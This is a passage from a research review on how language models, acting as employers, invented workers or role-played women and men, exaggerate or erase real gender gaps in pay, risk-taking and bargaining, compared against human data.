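The 13% figure comes from real workers, who differ in experience, hours and employer, whereas the models compared candidates with the same biography. It therefore doesn't show that the models were too generous to women. To judge a simulated employer, we need to know how real employers would pay two candidates with the same biography.

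The comparison with labor statistics is fairer when the model invents the whole worker, because then it also chooses the age, career and salary. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to generate profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The models were Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral-medium and one identified only as GPT-4. They generated over 1.5 million profiles, 10,000 per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which produced 1,000.

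In the official figures, the median pay gap across the occupations that could be compared was $7,592 in favor of men. In the salaries given by GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, the median gap was $0, and in Gemini's it was $750. Real male software developers, for example, earned about $14,000 more than female ones, while three of the models gave both the same salary.

By the formula for distortion, GPT-4's result is 0 − 7,592, or −$7,592. This is a clear case of erasure, and it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the invented workers to study unequal pay. There are two reasons not to take the zero too literally:

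- The comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations, depending on the model. The others either had too few real workers of one gender for official pay figures or had invented workers of only one gender.
- A median can hide small differences. If a model gave most women the same salary as men and a few women less, the median gap would be zero even though women earned less on average. Nghiem and colleagues compared averages for this reason, having found that the medians were almost identical.

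Neither would reduce the $7,592 gap to zero, but because of the second, GPT-4's gap might still have been as small as those in some audits of salary advice.

### Who the models imagine in each job

Some occupations dropped out of the pay comparison because the models had filled them entirely with women or entirely with men. In the typical occupation, 99% of the workers GPT-4 invented had the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues call this modal behavior, meaning that the model repeatedly returns the most likely kind of person, while a realistic sample would also include less likely ones.

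GPT-4 often chose the gender that is the real majority in an occupation, so its truck drivers were even more male than real ones and its nurses even more female. But models sometimes reversed the majority. Women are 23% of US chefs, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in reality. In 20 of the 27 reversals, a mostly male occupation became mostly female.

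The way a model assigns women and men to jobs can create a pay gap across a whole company even when women and men in the same job earn the same. Suppose a company has 100 engineers earning $100,000 and 100 assistants earning $50,000, and women hold 30 of the engineering jobs and 70 of the assistant jobs. Men then earn $20,000 more than women on average. If a model makes every engineer a man and every assistant a woman, the gap grows to $50,000. If it makes most of the engineers women, the gap could reverse.

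Simulated employers can have a similar effect by steering women toward lower-paid jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted their models so that each chose women for half of the openings, then compared the advertised wages. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9% less than those for which it chose men. The difference was 57% for Ministral, but a slightly older version of Llama chose women for better-paid jobs.

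Invented women and men in the same job can also differ in ways that affect pay. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. Compared with the men, the women were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men, so the age gap is exaggeration. (The researchers date the résumés to June 2024, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, so either the date or the model's name may be wrong.)

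GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés and rated older applicants higher. Age raised men's scores more than women's, but young women scored higher than young men.

A researcher who lets a model write Ms. Olson's résumé might therefore disadvantage her before the negotiation starts. If a simulated employer hypothetically paid 2% more for each year of experience, having 0.9 fewer years would lower her pay by about $1,800 on a $100,000 salary, even if the employer ignored her gender. Giving both Olsons the same résumé avoids this.

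*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports no systematic gender differences in the length of German résumés written by several models, or in their use of assertive and cooperative language. This is compatible with the differences described above, because résumés of equal length and similar tone can still describe careers of different lengths.

### Equal pay and unequal advice

These audits and the audits of salary advice together show that a model can give women and men equal pay when it invents workers or sets salaries, yet still advise women to ask for less than men.

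GPT-4 Turbo is the best example of a model whose gender gap depends on its role. Its January 2024 snapshot showed no significant pay gap when it acted as an employer. In the audit of advice about a job at Google, when users asked for themselves, the April snapshot recommended lower salaries to women than to men, but it showed no significant gap when it advised the employer. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap in callbacks but recommended lower salaries to women. It is a weaker example because callbacks and salaries are different outcomes, and because Gao and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning.

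One possible explanation is that the tasks require different judgments. A salary offer or a salary field in a profile depends mostly on what the job pays, and van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models largely treated salary as a feature of the occupation. Advice about what to request also depends on the person asking, including how ambitious or cautious they seem. The stereotype that women don't ask is about requests, so it may affect the advice much more than the offer. I find this explanation the most convincing, but nobody has tested it directly.

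Training may also matter. Comparing identical résumés with different names is a familiar test of discrimination, and developers have had good reason to train models to pass it. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a question seems likely to reveal bias, which would explain why so many favor women in hiring. Salary advice to a single user looks less like a test. That difference would fit the earlier suspicion that OpenAI has to suppress each biased behavior separately, but outside researchers can't see its training examples.

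The studies also differ in how strongly they signal gender and in how much information they give the model, from a full career history in the hiring audits to a few words in the profile prompts. But GPT-4 erased the pay gap with very little information, so a lack of detail can't be the whole explanation.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the model snapshot, job, résumé, pair of names and gender cue the same, and change only the model's role. The model would advise Ms. Olson on what to request, advise her employer on what to offer, make the offer as the employer, and invent someone like her who already has the job. The researcher would compare average salaries as well as medians. None of these studies did all of this.

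Until someone does, a researcher shouldn't combine the roles in one simulated company and assume they fit together. Such a company might pay its existing staff equally and make equal offers, while its women asked for less on a chatbot's advice. Its gender gap in new salaries would then come entirely from what women request, whereas among the MIT graduates the gap was already there in the first offer.

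## Experiments that cast the model as a woman or a man

Researchers can learn how a model simulates a woman only by having it play one. Few experiments do anything like this, and nearly all of them use games, gambles or haggling over goods rather than pay negotiations. They are still the most direct evidence on simulated women, because the gender cue applies to the character who makes the decision.

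### Mr. and Ms. in the ultimatum game

The method behind the Olson example comes from Aher and colleagues, who used it for the ultimatum game. In their version, the proposer has $10 and offers the responder a whole number of dollars. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Real people often reject offers as low as $1, though someone who cared only about money would accept them.

Aher and colleagues gave a model a short description of the game in which, for example, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4. The description ended with "Ms. Huang decides to", and they recorded the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They matched each of their 500 surnames with five others, one from each racial group, and used all four combinations of "Mr." and "Ms." for each match. They tested the resulting 10,000 pairs of names with every offer from $0 to $10.

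The largest model tested on this game reproduced the general human pattern. Its simulated responders nearly always accepted half the money or more, and rarely accepted $0 or $1. But at $2 the titles made a large difference. Simulated men accepted that offer from a woman 60% of the time on average, while simulated women accepted it from a man only 20% of the time. The acceptance rates for the two kinds of pair barely overlapped.

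The 40-point gap between men responding to women (60 percent accepted) and women responding to men (20 percent) combines the effects of the responder's gender and the proposer's. Acceptance rates were similar when both players were men and when both were women. If that shared rate is x, then averaged over male and female proposers, men accepted (60 + x) ÷ 2 percent of the time and women (20 + x) ÷ 2, a difference of about 20 points whatever x is. By the same calculation, offers from women were accepted about 20 points more often than offers from men. The other player's title therefore mattered about as much as the responder's own.

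Studies of people show no such stable gap. Aher and colleagues note that their result fits the "chivalry hypothesis", which predicts that men accept more from women, but that results from human studies of this game conflict on gender differences. Bejarano, Busso and Santos (2025), in *Strategic Interactions and Gender Cues*, ran a large online experiment in six Latin American countries and randomly decided whether players learned their partner's gender. On average this knowledge did not change behavior, though men offered larger shares to women. That finding concerns what men offer, whereas the simulated men were generous in what they accepted. The simulated gap, which separates the two groups almost completely, is probably exaggerated. Measuring the exaggeration would require human responders in the same four pairings.

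The model was text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, so the result is not evidence about GPT-4. Aher and colleagues used GPT-4 only for general-knowledge questions, where it introduced a different distortion by giving most of its simulated people exact knowledge of obscure facts, such as the melting point of aluminum.

### Fairness and losses as Joseph or Kelly

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested two open-weight models but no GPT models. Google's Gemma-7B played the ultimatum game, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 took a series of gambles. Each model played as Joseph (he/him), as Kelly (she/her) and with no stated gender. The study repeated every situation 100 times.

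The researchers summarized Gemma's play with two measures of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes:

value when behind = own money − α × (other's money − own money)

value when ahead = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

The first parameter, α, measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 ends up $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth nothing, so a responder with an α above one third will reject. The second parameter, β, which economists also call guilt, measures how much a player dislikes having more. Each dollar that a proposer gives away narrows the gap by $2, so a proposer with a β above 0.5 will share equally.

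People typically mind being behind (α of 0.6 to 1.0) more than being ahead (β of 0.2 to 0.3). Gemma showed the reverse pattern, with an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54. It offered nearly half and accepted almost anything.

(The α of 0.45 fits the second observation badly. By the formula, a responder with that value should refuse anything under about 24% of the pot. Some pots held only 2 units, where the smallest positive offer is already half, and including them may have raised the estimate.)

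Gender had little effect, and average offers stayed between 46% and 48% of the pot in every gender pairing. The smallest acceptable offer averaged 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. Female proposers had a slightly lower α and a slightly higher β than male ones, which fits a stereotype of women as considerate and accommodating. Corazzini and colleagues call the stereotype effects "modest but significant", though their main text gives no significance tests for them. They compare Gemma with people in general, not with women and men separately, so the study doesn't measure D, the simulated gender gap minus the human one.

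Gemma also differed from the older OpenAI model in the direction of the gender gap. Simulated women in Gemma settled for slightly less than men did, whereas in the OpenAI model women facing men were the hardest responders to satisfy.

The main measure for the gambles was loss aversion, λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. The usual human estimate is 2.25. Leaving other parameters aside, a person with that value would take a coin toss that could lose $100 only if it could also win at least $225. Qwen's value was 1.54 without a stated gender and 0.80 as either Joseph or Kelly. Stating a gender went along with a large drop in loss aversion, but which gender was stated made no difference. The other parameters were the same for both characters to within 0.001.

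Many human studies find women somewhat more averse to risk and losses than men, though others find hardly any difference. Qwen showed no difference between Joseph and Kelly, so compared with the first group of studies, it erases the gender difference those studies found. But Qwen's result may not be reliable, because three of the five fitted values are the same round numbers for both genders (0.8, 0.7 and 0.6). The fitting procedure may have stopped at a preset limit, which could have hidden a real difference.

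Corazzini and colleagues conclude that gender matters in social situations but not in abstract gambles. The contrast could equally reflect a difference between Gemma and Qwen, because one model played all the ultimatum games and the other made all the gambling decisions. The hypothesis is still reasonable, since gender differences in human pay negotiation also depend on the setting.

### Describing a woman and playing one

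A researcher can ask a model what Ms. Olson is like, or tell the model to be Ms. Olson and make a decision. The best evidence that these give different results comes from Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They used the same 400 written personas, half of them women, in three tasks:

1. The models read a persona and labeled the person risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor.
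2. The models played the person and divided $10 between a fund of US company shares and a safer government bond.
3. The models played the person and chose between gambles and certain amounts, from which the researchers calculated loss aversion.

The models were two small open-weight ones, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

| Task | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women | OLMo 2, men | OLMo 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
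| Labeled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Dollars in shares, out of 10 | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 both labeled nearly all the women as risk-averse and most of the men as not risk-averse. When the models played the same people as investors, the women put less into shares than the men, by $1.22 in Llama 3 and $0.63 in OLMo 2. Neither model showed a significant gender difference in the gambles.

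If risk aversion follows a bell curve of the same width in both genders, the gaps in the labels imply that the average woman is about 2.3 standard deviations more risk-averse than the average man. That is a larger difference than the one in height. Liu and colleagues describe the labels as consistent with research on people. The direction is consistent, but they had no human sample to compare the size with, for the labels or for the other tasks. Compared with the usual finding that women are more cautious, the same models with the same personas seem to exaggerate the gender difference in the labels and erase it in the gambles.

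Another model, Qwen 2.5, wrote the personas, which include jobs, hobbies and political views. One describes a male software engineer in Dubai who is interested in day trading. If Qwen gave men that kind of interest more often, some of the gap in the first two tasks comes from these details and not from gender alone. This doesn't explain why the gap changed between tasks, since the personas stayed the same.

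Liu and colleagues suspect that the models can't handle demographic details in complex decisions. Alternatively, asking a model for a label may prompt it to generalize about women, while a gamble gives it numbers to work with. Under either explanation, a gender gap could appear in a pay negotiation, which involves numbers but has no right answer.

The researchers treat the lack of a gender gap in the gambles as a fault. To fix it, they took the labels from the first task as the correct risk attitude for each persona and trained the models to prefer statements that matched the label, such as a liking for safe investments, over statements that didn't. Because these labels are the models' own descriptions, not measurements of real people, training on them could carry a stereotyped 70-point gap into decisions where simulated women and men had behaved alike.

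Applied to Ms. Olson, the two approaches might be "Would Ms. Olson ask for more?" and "You are Ms. Olson. Reply to this email." The ultimatum game prompt falls somewhere between them, because the model completed a sentence about Ms. Huang in the third person. This wording might partly explain the game's large gender gap, though Aher and colleagues didn't compare it with a second-person prompt.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models given a persona resembled outsiders' accounts of a group more than they resembled its members. This is probably because people seldom state their own gender or ethnicity when they write, so text that mentions a woman's gender was often written by someone else. Even when told to act as Ms. Olson rather than describe her, a model may therefore behave as other people expect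 a woman to behave.

Sometimes the researcher's wording produces the gender gap. In the simulated shop of *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), buyers' purchases differed by their stated gender, by 6.3 percentage points in one case and 23.3 in another. But the prompt had asked the buyers whether a product suited someone of their gender. When the researchers removed that question and the definitions of traits such as pickiness, keeping only the stated gender, both differences fell to about 2 points or less and were no longer significant. The buyers still reacted to prices. A salary prompt that told Ms. Olson to consider how a woman would respond could create a gender gap in the same way.

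### GPT-4o in four games

Wang and colleagues' own experiments include a model from the GPT-4 family, the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, along with DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. The models played four games:

- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the models played the proposer and the responder in separate runs.
- In the public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone.
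- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box adds to the winnings, but one contains a bomb that destroys them.

The researchers ran each version 100 times and compared the results with existing data on people. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave away exactly half in every dictator game, and as a responder it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in every run. It accepted lower offers than people do and took fewer risks in the bomb game. Its answers also varied far less, with an average standard deviation of 0.054, compared with 0.231 for people, on a scale where the full range of possible answers is 1.

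Next, the researchers gave each model 14 personas, one at a time, with instructions such as "I want you to act as a male decision maker". Eight specified gender, age, education or ethnicity, and six specified an occupation. They compared the model's decisions under each persona with its decisions without one. With four models and five decisions, that made 280 tests.

Personas significantly changed the average decision in 35.7% of the tests. Occupations did so in 48.3% and the other traits in 26.3%. The share was highest for responders in the ultimatum game, at 51.8%, and lowest for decisions in the public goods game, at 12.5%. If the prompt describes Ms. Olson as an engineer, the word "engineer" could affect her decision more than "Ms." does.

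None of these percentages measures a gender gap. Wang and colleagues plot the results for the male and female personas but don't discuss them, and they compare each persona with a no-persona baseline instead of comparing the two with each other. They cite earlier work in which "male" and "female" could move a model's answers in the same direction, so both personas could differ significantly from the baseline without differing from each other.

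The number of significant results is also a poor measure of how large the effects are when a model's answers vary so little. With 100 runs per condition and GPT-4o's average spread, a persona would have to shift the answer by only about $1.50 out of $100 for the difference to be significant, before any correction for the number of tests. With 100 people per condition, whose answers vary more, the shift would have to be about $6.40.

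In a separate set of tasks, the researchers measured economic rationality, meaning how consistently a player chooses when prices change. No persona affected it significantly in any model. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o mini scored about the same on exam questions whether it was cast as a woman or a man.

The format of the answer mattered at least as much as the persona. When the models had to pick from a list of options instead of naming any amount, 55% of the tests showed a significant change. A researcher who lets Ms. Olson only accept or ask for more may therefore get different results from one who lets her write a counteroffer.

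### Cautious whatever the gender

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) matched simulated individuals to real ones most closely, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*. They used survey data from 1,307 people in four cities who had chosen between lotteries. For each person, they told GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to play someone of the same age, gender, education, income and city. They ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer.

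They measured caution with a parameter r, which is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and higher for someone more averse to it. The value of winning an amount x is:

U(x) = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

| City | People in the sample | Real people (r) | GPT-4o (r) | o1-mini (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
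| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than real people in all four cities. One of the Sydney lotteries was a coin toss between $0.50 and $20, worth $10.25 on average. By the formula, someone with the average r for real people would swap it for a guaranteed $7.33, while someone with GPT-4o's r would settle for $1.72. The smaller o1-mini came closer to real people in every city, although it was not cautious enough in Hong Kong.

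Song and colleagues report averages for each city but not separately for women and men, so we can't tell whether the simulated women were even more cautious than the simulated men. The Dhaka sample, mostly taxi drivers, included no women. But the study does reveal an error that D wouldn't measure. If GPT-4o's caution carried over to pay, both Olsons would ask for more too rarely. And if almost everyone accepted the first offer, any simulated gender gap would be small, even if real applicants have a larger one.

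GPT-4o was also more cautious than people in the bomb game, so the pattern isn't limited to one kind of lottery, but its strength depends on the prompt. Song and colleagues told the models to weigh the expected income against the potential risks, which may have encouraged caution. When they translated the prompt into Chinese for the Nanjing respondents, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the real value of 0.13.

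### Buyers and sellers with a stated gender

Only one of these experiments has a GPT-4 family model bargain as women and men. In a 2026 article in the journal *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi had GPT-4 Turbo play both buyer and seller. Each was a woman or a man who was White, Black, Asian or Latino. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's gender and race, and in others neither did.

Whichever side knew the other's identity made more profit than in the blind negotiations. A female buyer who knew the seller's identity could benefit too, so the result doesn't show that women simply lose. The higher profits suggest that GPT-4 Turbo used the other party's identity when it bargained, although gender and race shouldn't change what the goods are worth.

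OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a software vendor's summary of the study, includes some of the figures. In the blind negotiations, sellers opened at $48.50 on average and made a profit of $5.85. When sellers knew who the buyer was, they made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from White ones. Their opening prices and profits also seem to have been higher with female buyers, but the summary gives no dollar amounts for women and men. Because it is a secondhand account, it is weak evidence even for the direction of the gender difference.

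Khaki and Choi gave some of the buyers a richer persona, telling them to act desperate and to plead and beg. According to OwnYourAI, these buyers made counteroffers that were 13% lower, negotiated for 23% longer and gained between $6.13 and $6.65, about six times the $1.03 gap between Latino and White buyers. The instruction made the buyers better off but did not remove the disparities between groups, though Khaki and Choi see such instructions as a way to help disadvantaged groups get fairer results.

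Small additions to a persona prompt could therefore distort a simulation. If a researcher describes Ms. Olson as a single mother who badly needs the job but gives Mr. Olson no such detail, the difference in their pay might come mostly from her need for the job, and the researcher could mistake it for a gender gap. Begging also probably works less well on real employers than it did on GPT-4 Turbo playing the seller. When a model bargains against itself, tactics that people would ignore may succeed.

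Khaki and Choi's main comparison is with blind negotiations between models, not with people, so it can reveal gender bias but not distortion.

A model that matches people's results may still negotiate differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people with several leading models in bargaining games under identical conditions. The models achieved total gains similar to people's but used different, more conservative strategies. Simulated women could likewise end up with realistic pay without negotiating as real women do, and their pay might no longer be realistic if the researcher changed the employer's tactics.

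### No human benchmark for a simulated salary negotiation

No published study seems to have had a GPT model play women and men in a salary negotiation and then compared them with real negotiators. This gap in the research limits what anyone can conclude about Ms. Olson. Several studies come close, but each lacks something essential:

| Study | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Aher and colleagues | Simulated women and men, and human results for the same game | A GPT-4 model, and a stable human gender gap |
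| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o playing real, identifiable respondents | A comparison of women with men, and any negotiation |
| Khaki and Choi | GPT-4 Turbo bargaining as women and men | Pay, and a comparison with people |
| Born and colleagues | Salaries, and a recent GPT model | A simulated participant, since the model only gave advice |

The value of D for pay negotiation is therefore unknown for every version of GPT, and the other experiments don't settle its sign. Simulated women were harder to satisfy than men in one ultimatum game and slightly easier in another. Models described women as far more cautious than men, but simulated women were only a little more cautious when they invested and no different when they gambled. Some of these results could support a claim of exaggeration, and others a claim of erasure.

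A study that the University of Southern California announced in 2021 may provide a suitable human benchmark. Women and men negotiated their salaries with a virtual agent, a computer character that didn't know their gender. The researchers said their results countered some earlier work suggesting that women are worse at negotiating salaries. Because the agent couldn't treat women differently, any gender gap in the results would have to come from how the participants negotiated, which is what a model standing in for them should reproduce. A researcher could have a current GPT model negotiate with the same agent, as Ms. Olson and as Mr. Olson, and compare its offers and final salaries with those of the real participants.

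## Large comparisons of simulated and human samples

In some of the experiments described so far, simulated women and men differed more than real women and men probably do, and in others they hardly differed. Each experiment covers only one or a few tasks, so it is hard to distinguish a general tendency from a quirk of one prompt. Larger comparisons, covering dozens of survey questions or more than a hundred published experiments, suggest that models often exaggerate how much a person's background matters. They also suggest that models reproduce most published effects but make them too large. In two of the largest comparisons, models did worse on studies of gender than on studies of other subjects.

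### How strongly a group predicts an answer

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated answers with real people's answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the latter answered in 63 countries. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents, including age, sex and education, and asked how each person would answer. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, so the results are not direct evidence about GPT.

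The researchers wanted to know whether the models treat a person's group as more important than it is. They used a standard measure called η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

It is 0 if the group says nothing about the answer and 1 if it fully determines it. Their stereotyping index is the difference between models and people:

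stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² in people

In the invented example from the beginning of this reference, 60% of real men and 50% of real women ask for more money, so gender explains about 1% of the variation in who asks. In Model A, 70% of simulated men and 40% of simulated women ask, so gender explains about 9%, and the index is the difference, 0.08. Even a gap of 30 percentage points leaves most of the variation unexplained, because many simulated women ask and many simulated men don't.

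The index ignores the direction of a difference, so it can miss a reversal. In Model C, 70% of men and 78% of women ask, which is the wrong direction. Gender still explains about 1% of the variation, and the index is almost exactly zero. Anyone who uses the index to check a simulated pay negotiation should also report D.

Chen and colleagues found that political views explained much more of the variation in models' answers to some survey questions than in real people's answers. One question asked whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

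The first of these results shows that the models exaggerated the divide over gender roles between liberals, conservatives and those in between. It does not compare women with men, and it would be the same whether or not women and men disagreed.

Chen and colleagues list sex among their groupings but report no separate result for it. They may not have calculated one for both surveys. The World Values Survey's 16 questions and four groupings would give 64 combinations, but the index covers at most 32. The examples they discuss concern country and education.

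The political examples are also extreme. On the US questions, the median index was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt, which is closer to the invented Model A than to the result for gender roles. Some of this may be due to chance, because the researchers calculated η² for people from the full surveys but for the models from about 100 respondents per question. In a sample that small, groups will differ somewhat even if the grouping has no effect. With seven political groups and 100 answers, chance would produce an η² of about 0.06 on average. Chance can't explain a figure of 60% or more, but it could account for much of the median index. With two groups, such as women and men, it would add only about 0.01.

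Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked for probabilities on the US questions, the median index was 0.104 for Sonnet and 0.059 for the smaller Haiku.

### Less variety within groups, wider gaps between them

A model can make women both too similar to one another and too different from men. Suppose five women and five men receive the same job offer and request the following salaries, in thousands of dollars. The figures are invented.

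| | Requests | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real women | 90, 100, 105, 110, 120 | 105 | 30 |
| Real men | 95, 105, 110, 115, 125 | 110 | 30 |
| Simulated women | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 100 | 4 |
| Simulated men | 113, 114, 115, 116, 117 | 115 | 4 |

The real gap is $5,000 and the simulated gap is $15,000, so D is $10,000. The range within each gender shrinks from $30,000 to $4,000 in the simulation. If we pair every woman with every man, the woman requests more in 8 of the 25 real pairs and in none of the simulated ones. Gender explains about 6% of the variation among the real people and 97% among the simulated ones.

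Most of that increase comes from the loss of variety. If the simulated gap were also $5,000, D would be zero, but gender would still explain about 76% of the simulated variation. A high stereotyping index can therefore mean that a model exaggerates the gap, makes the members of each group too similar, or both.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly by comparing the groups with the highest and lowest shares of people at one end of the answer scale. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Small samples inflate this measure too, but some errors are far too large for that to be the only reason. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points among real people and by 74 points in the model's answers.

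This can happen when the model gives the most likely answer for each kind of person. If 55% of men and 45% of women would ask for more money, a model that always chose the likelier answer would make every man ask and every woman accept, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Among the Australian employees, however, 75% of men and 66% of women had asked, so the same model would make everyone ask and the gap would disappear. Always choosing the likelier answer can therefore exaggerate a gap in one task and erase it in another, which may partly explain why the single experiments disagree.

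Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer made the simulated sample as a whole more realistic. On the US questions, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. But Sonnet's median stereotyping index rose from 0.081 to 0.104. A simulation can thus have a realistic mix of answers overall while giving too many of one kind to women and too many of another to men.

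*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) had already reported this loss of variety in text-davinci-003, a predecessor of GPT-4. The paper tested the model on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments with real people.

### Whose idea of a woman

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that the way developers train current models prevents the models from capturing how identities such as gender and race shape people's answers, which may make even the typical simulated woman inaccurate. One sign of this limitation is that, as described earlier, simulated members of a group tend to resemble outsiders' accounts of it.

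Outsiders can be right or wrong about how women respond to a job offer. The US recruiters' guesses about MBA students were accurate, but the public was badly wrong in guessing that fewer women than men in the same kind of program had negotiated.

The problem could also be smaller for women than for other groups. Women write a lot about women and work, including first-person accounts of asking for a raise, whereas a small minority may appear in the training text mostly through other people's descriptions. A general tendency across groups therefore does not establish that simulated women resemble men's idea of women.

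A researcher could test this for pay negotiation by collecting three sets of answers to the same job offer. Real women would answer for themselves, real men would answer as they think a woman would, and the model would answer as Ms. Olson. If the model's answers were closer to the men's than to the women's, its Ms. Olson would reflect an outsider's idea of how women respond. The three sets would need similar instructions, because people may give more stereotyped answers when imagining a category of person than when imagining someone they know.

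### Predicting individual people

Simulated samples are usually better at reproducing averages than at predicting an individual's answers. Chen and colleagues compared language models with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. On the US questions, the best language model predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, the same as the table. A standard statistical model using the same personal details reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the language models got 17% to 28% right, compared with about 39% for the table.

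If a company already has survey answers from its employees and wants to know which of them will ask for a raise, a table based on those answers may well predict this better than GPT, and would be cheaper. But the table can't be used for new questions, which are the main reason to use a language model.

Small changes to the prompt can also change the simulated person's answer. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the US questions, Sonnet changed 9.8% of its predictions and Haiku 10.8%. When they repeated the same prompt, Sonnet changed only 1.1% and Haiku 2.6%. A researcher using the Olson prompt should therefore put "accept" first in half the requests and "ask for more" first in the other half. Otherwise, the order could shift the rate of asking, and also the gender gap if it affects Ms. and Mr. Olson differently.

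More detailed personas may help. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who built digital twins of 1,000 people from long interviews. The twins matched those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This result doesn't contradict the conclusions of Chen and colleagues, which are limited to short demographic profiles.

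There is some doubt about how far the success of digital twins extends, though. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. Even a good twin of Ms. Olson would require an interview with a real Ms. Olson, who could answer the question about the job offer herself.

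### Replicating published experiments

Experiments compare people who see different versions of a situation, rather than people who differ in background, as surveys do. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 the materials of 156 published experiments in psychology and management. In each experiment, people had read about an invented situation and said what they thought or would do, a task similar to the Olson prompt.

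According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the experiments came from five leading journals. They included nearly 700 tests of main effects (overall differences between conditions) and more than 160 tests of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The team ran the original analyses on the models' answers.

| Original result with people | What the models' answers showed |
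|---|---|
| A main effect | The same effect in 73–81% of tests |
| An interaction | The same interaction in 46–63% of tests |
| No significant effect | A significant effect in 68–83% of tests |

The high replication rate for main effects means that a researcher who tried out an experiment on GPT-4 would usually learn which condition would produce the higher average. But the team adapted the materials for the models, adding explanations and highlighting information that the models had missed. Researchers who paste in a questionnaire without such changes may have less success.

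The lower rate for interactions is more relevant to gender. When employers said that pay was negotiable, the difference in how often real women and men negotiated disappeared. This is an interaction because the effect of the statement depends on the applicant's gender. GPT-4 could correctly predict that the statement makes people more likely to negotiate but fail to predict that it closes the gender gap.

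The last row of the table is concerning because the models usually produced a significant effect where people had shown none. Cui and colleagues point out that the models' answers contain less noise, so a small but real effect would be easier to detect. But a model can also learn a common belief about an effect that doesn't exist. If real women and men negotiated equally often in some setting, a significant gap in the simulated data would not be good evidence that the human study had missed a real one.

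The models' effects were also too large, about two to three times the human effects on the Fisher's z scale. A correlation of 0.20 between condition and answer in people, a typical small effect, would be between 0.38 and 0.54 in the models. Li Ning, who led the team, suggested to Tsinghua University that repeated requests to the same model produce larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them.

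The smaller differences within groups would inflate standardized effect sizes, such as Cohen's d, even if the gap itself were correct. In the salary example, the real gap of $5,000 is half a standard deviation, because the standard deviation is about $10,000. If a model kept the $5,000 gap but shrank the standard deviation to $1,400, the gap would be about 3.5 standard deviations. Researchers testing whether a model exaggerates the gender gap in requests should therefore compare the simulated and real gaps in dollars.

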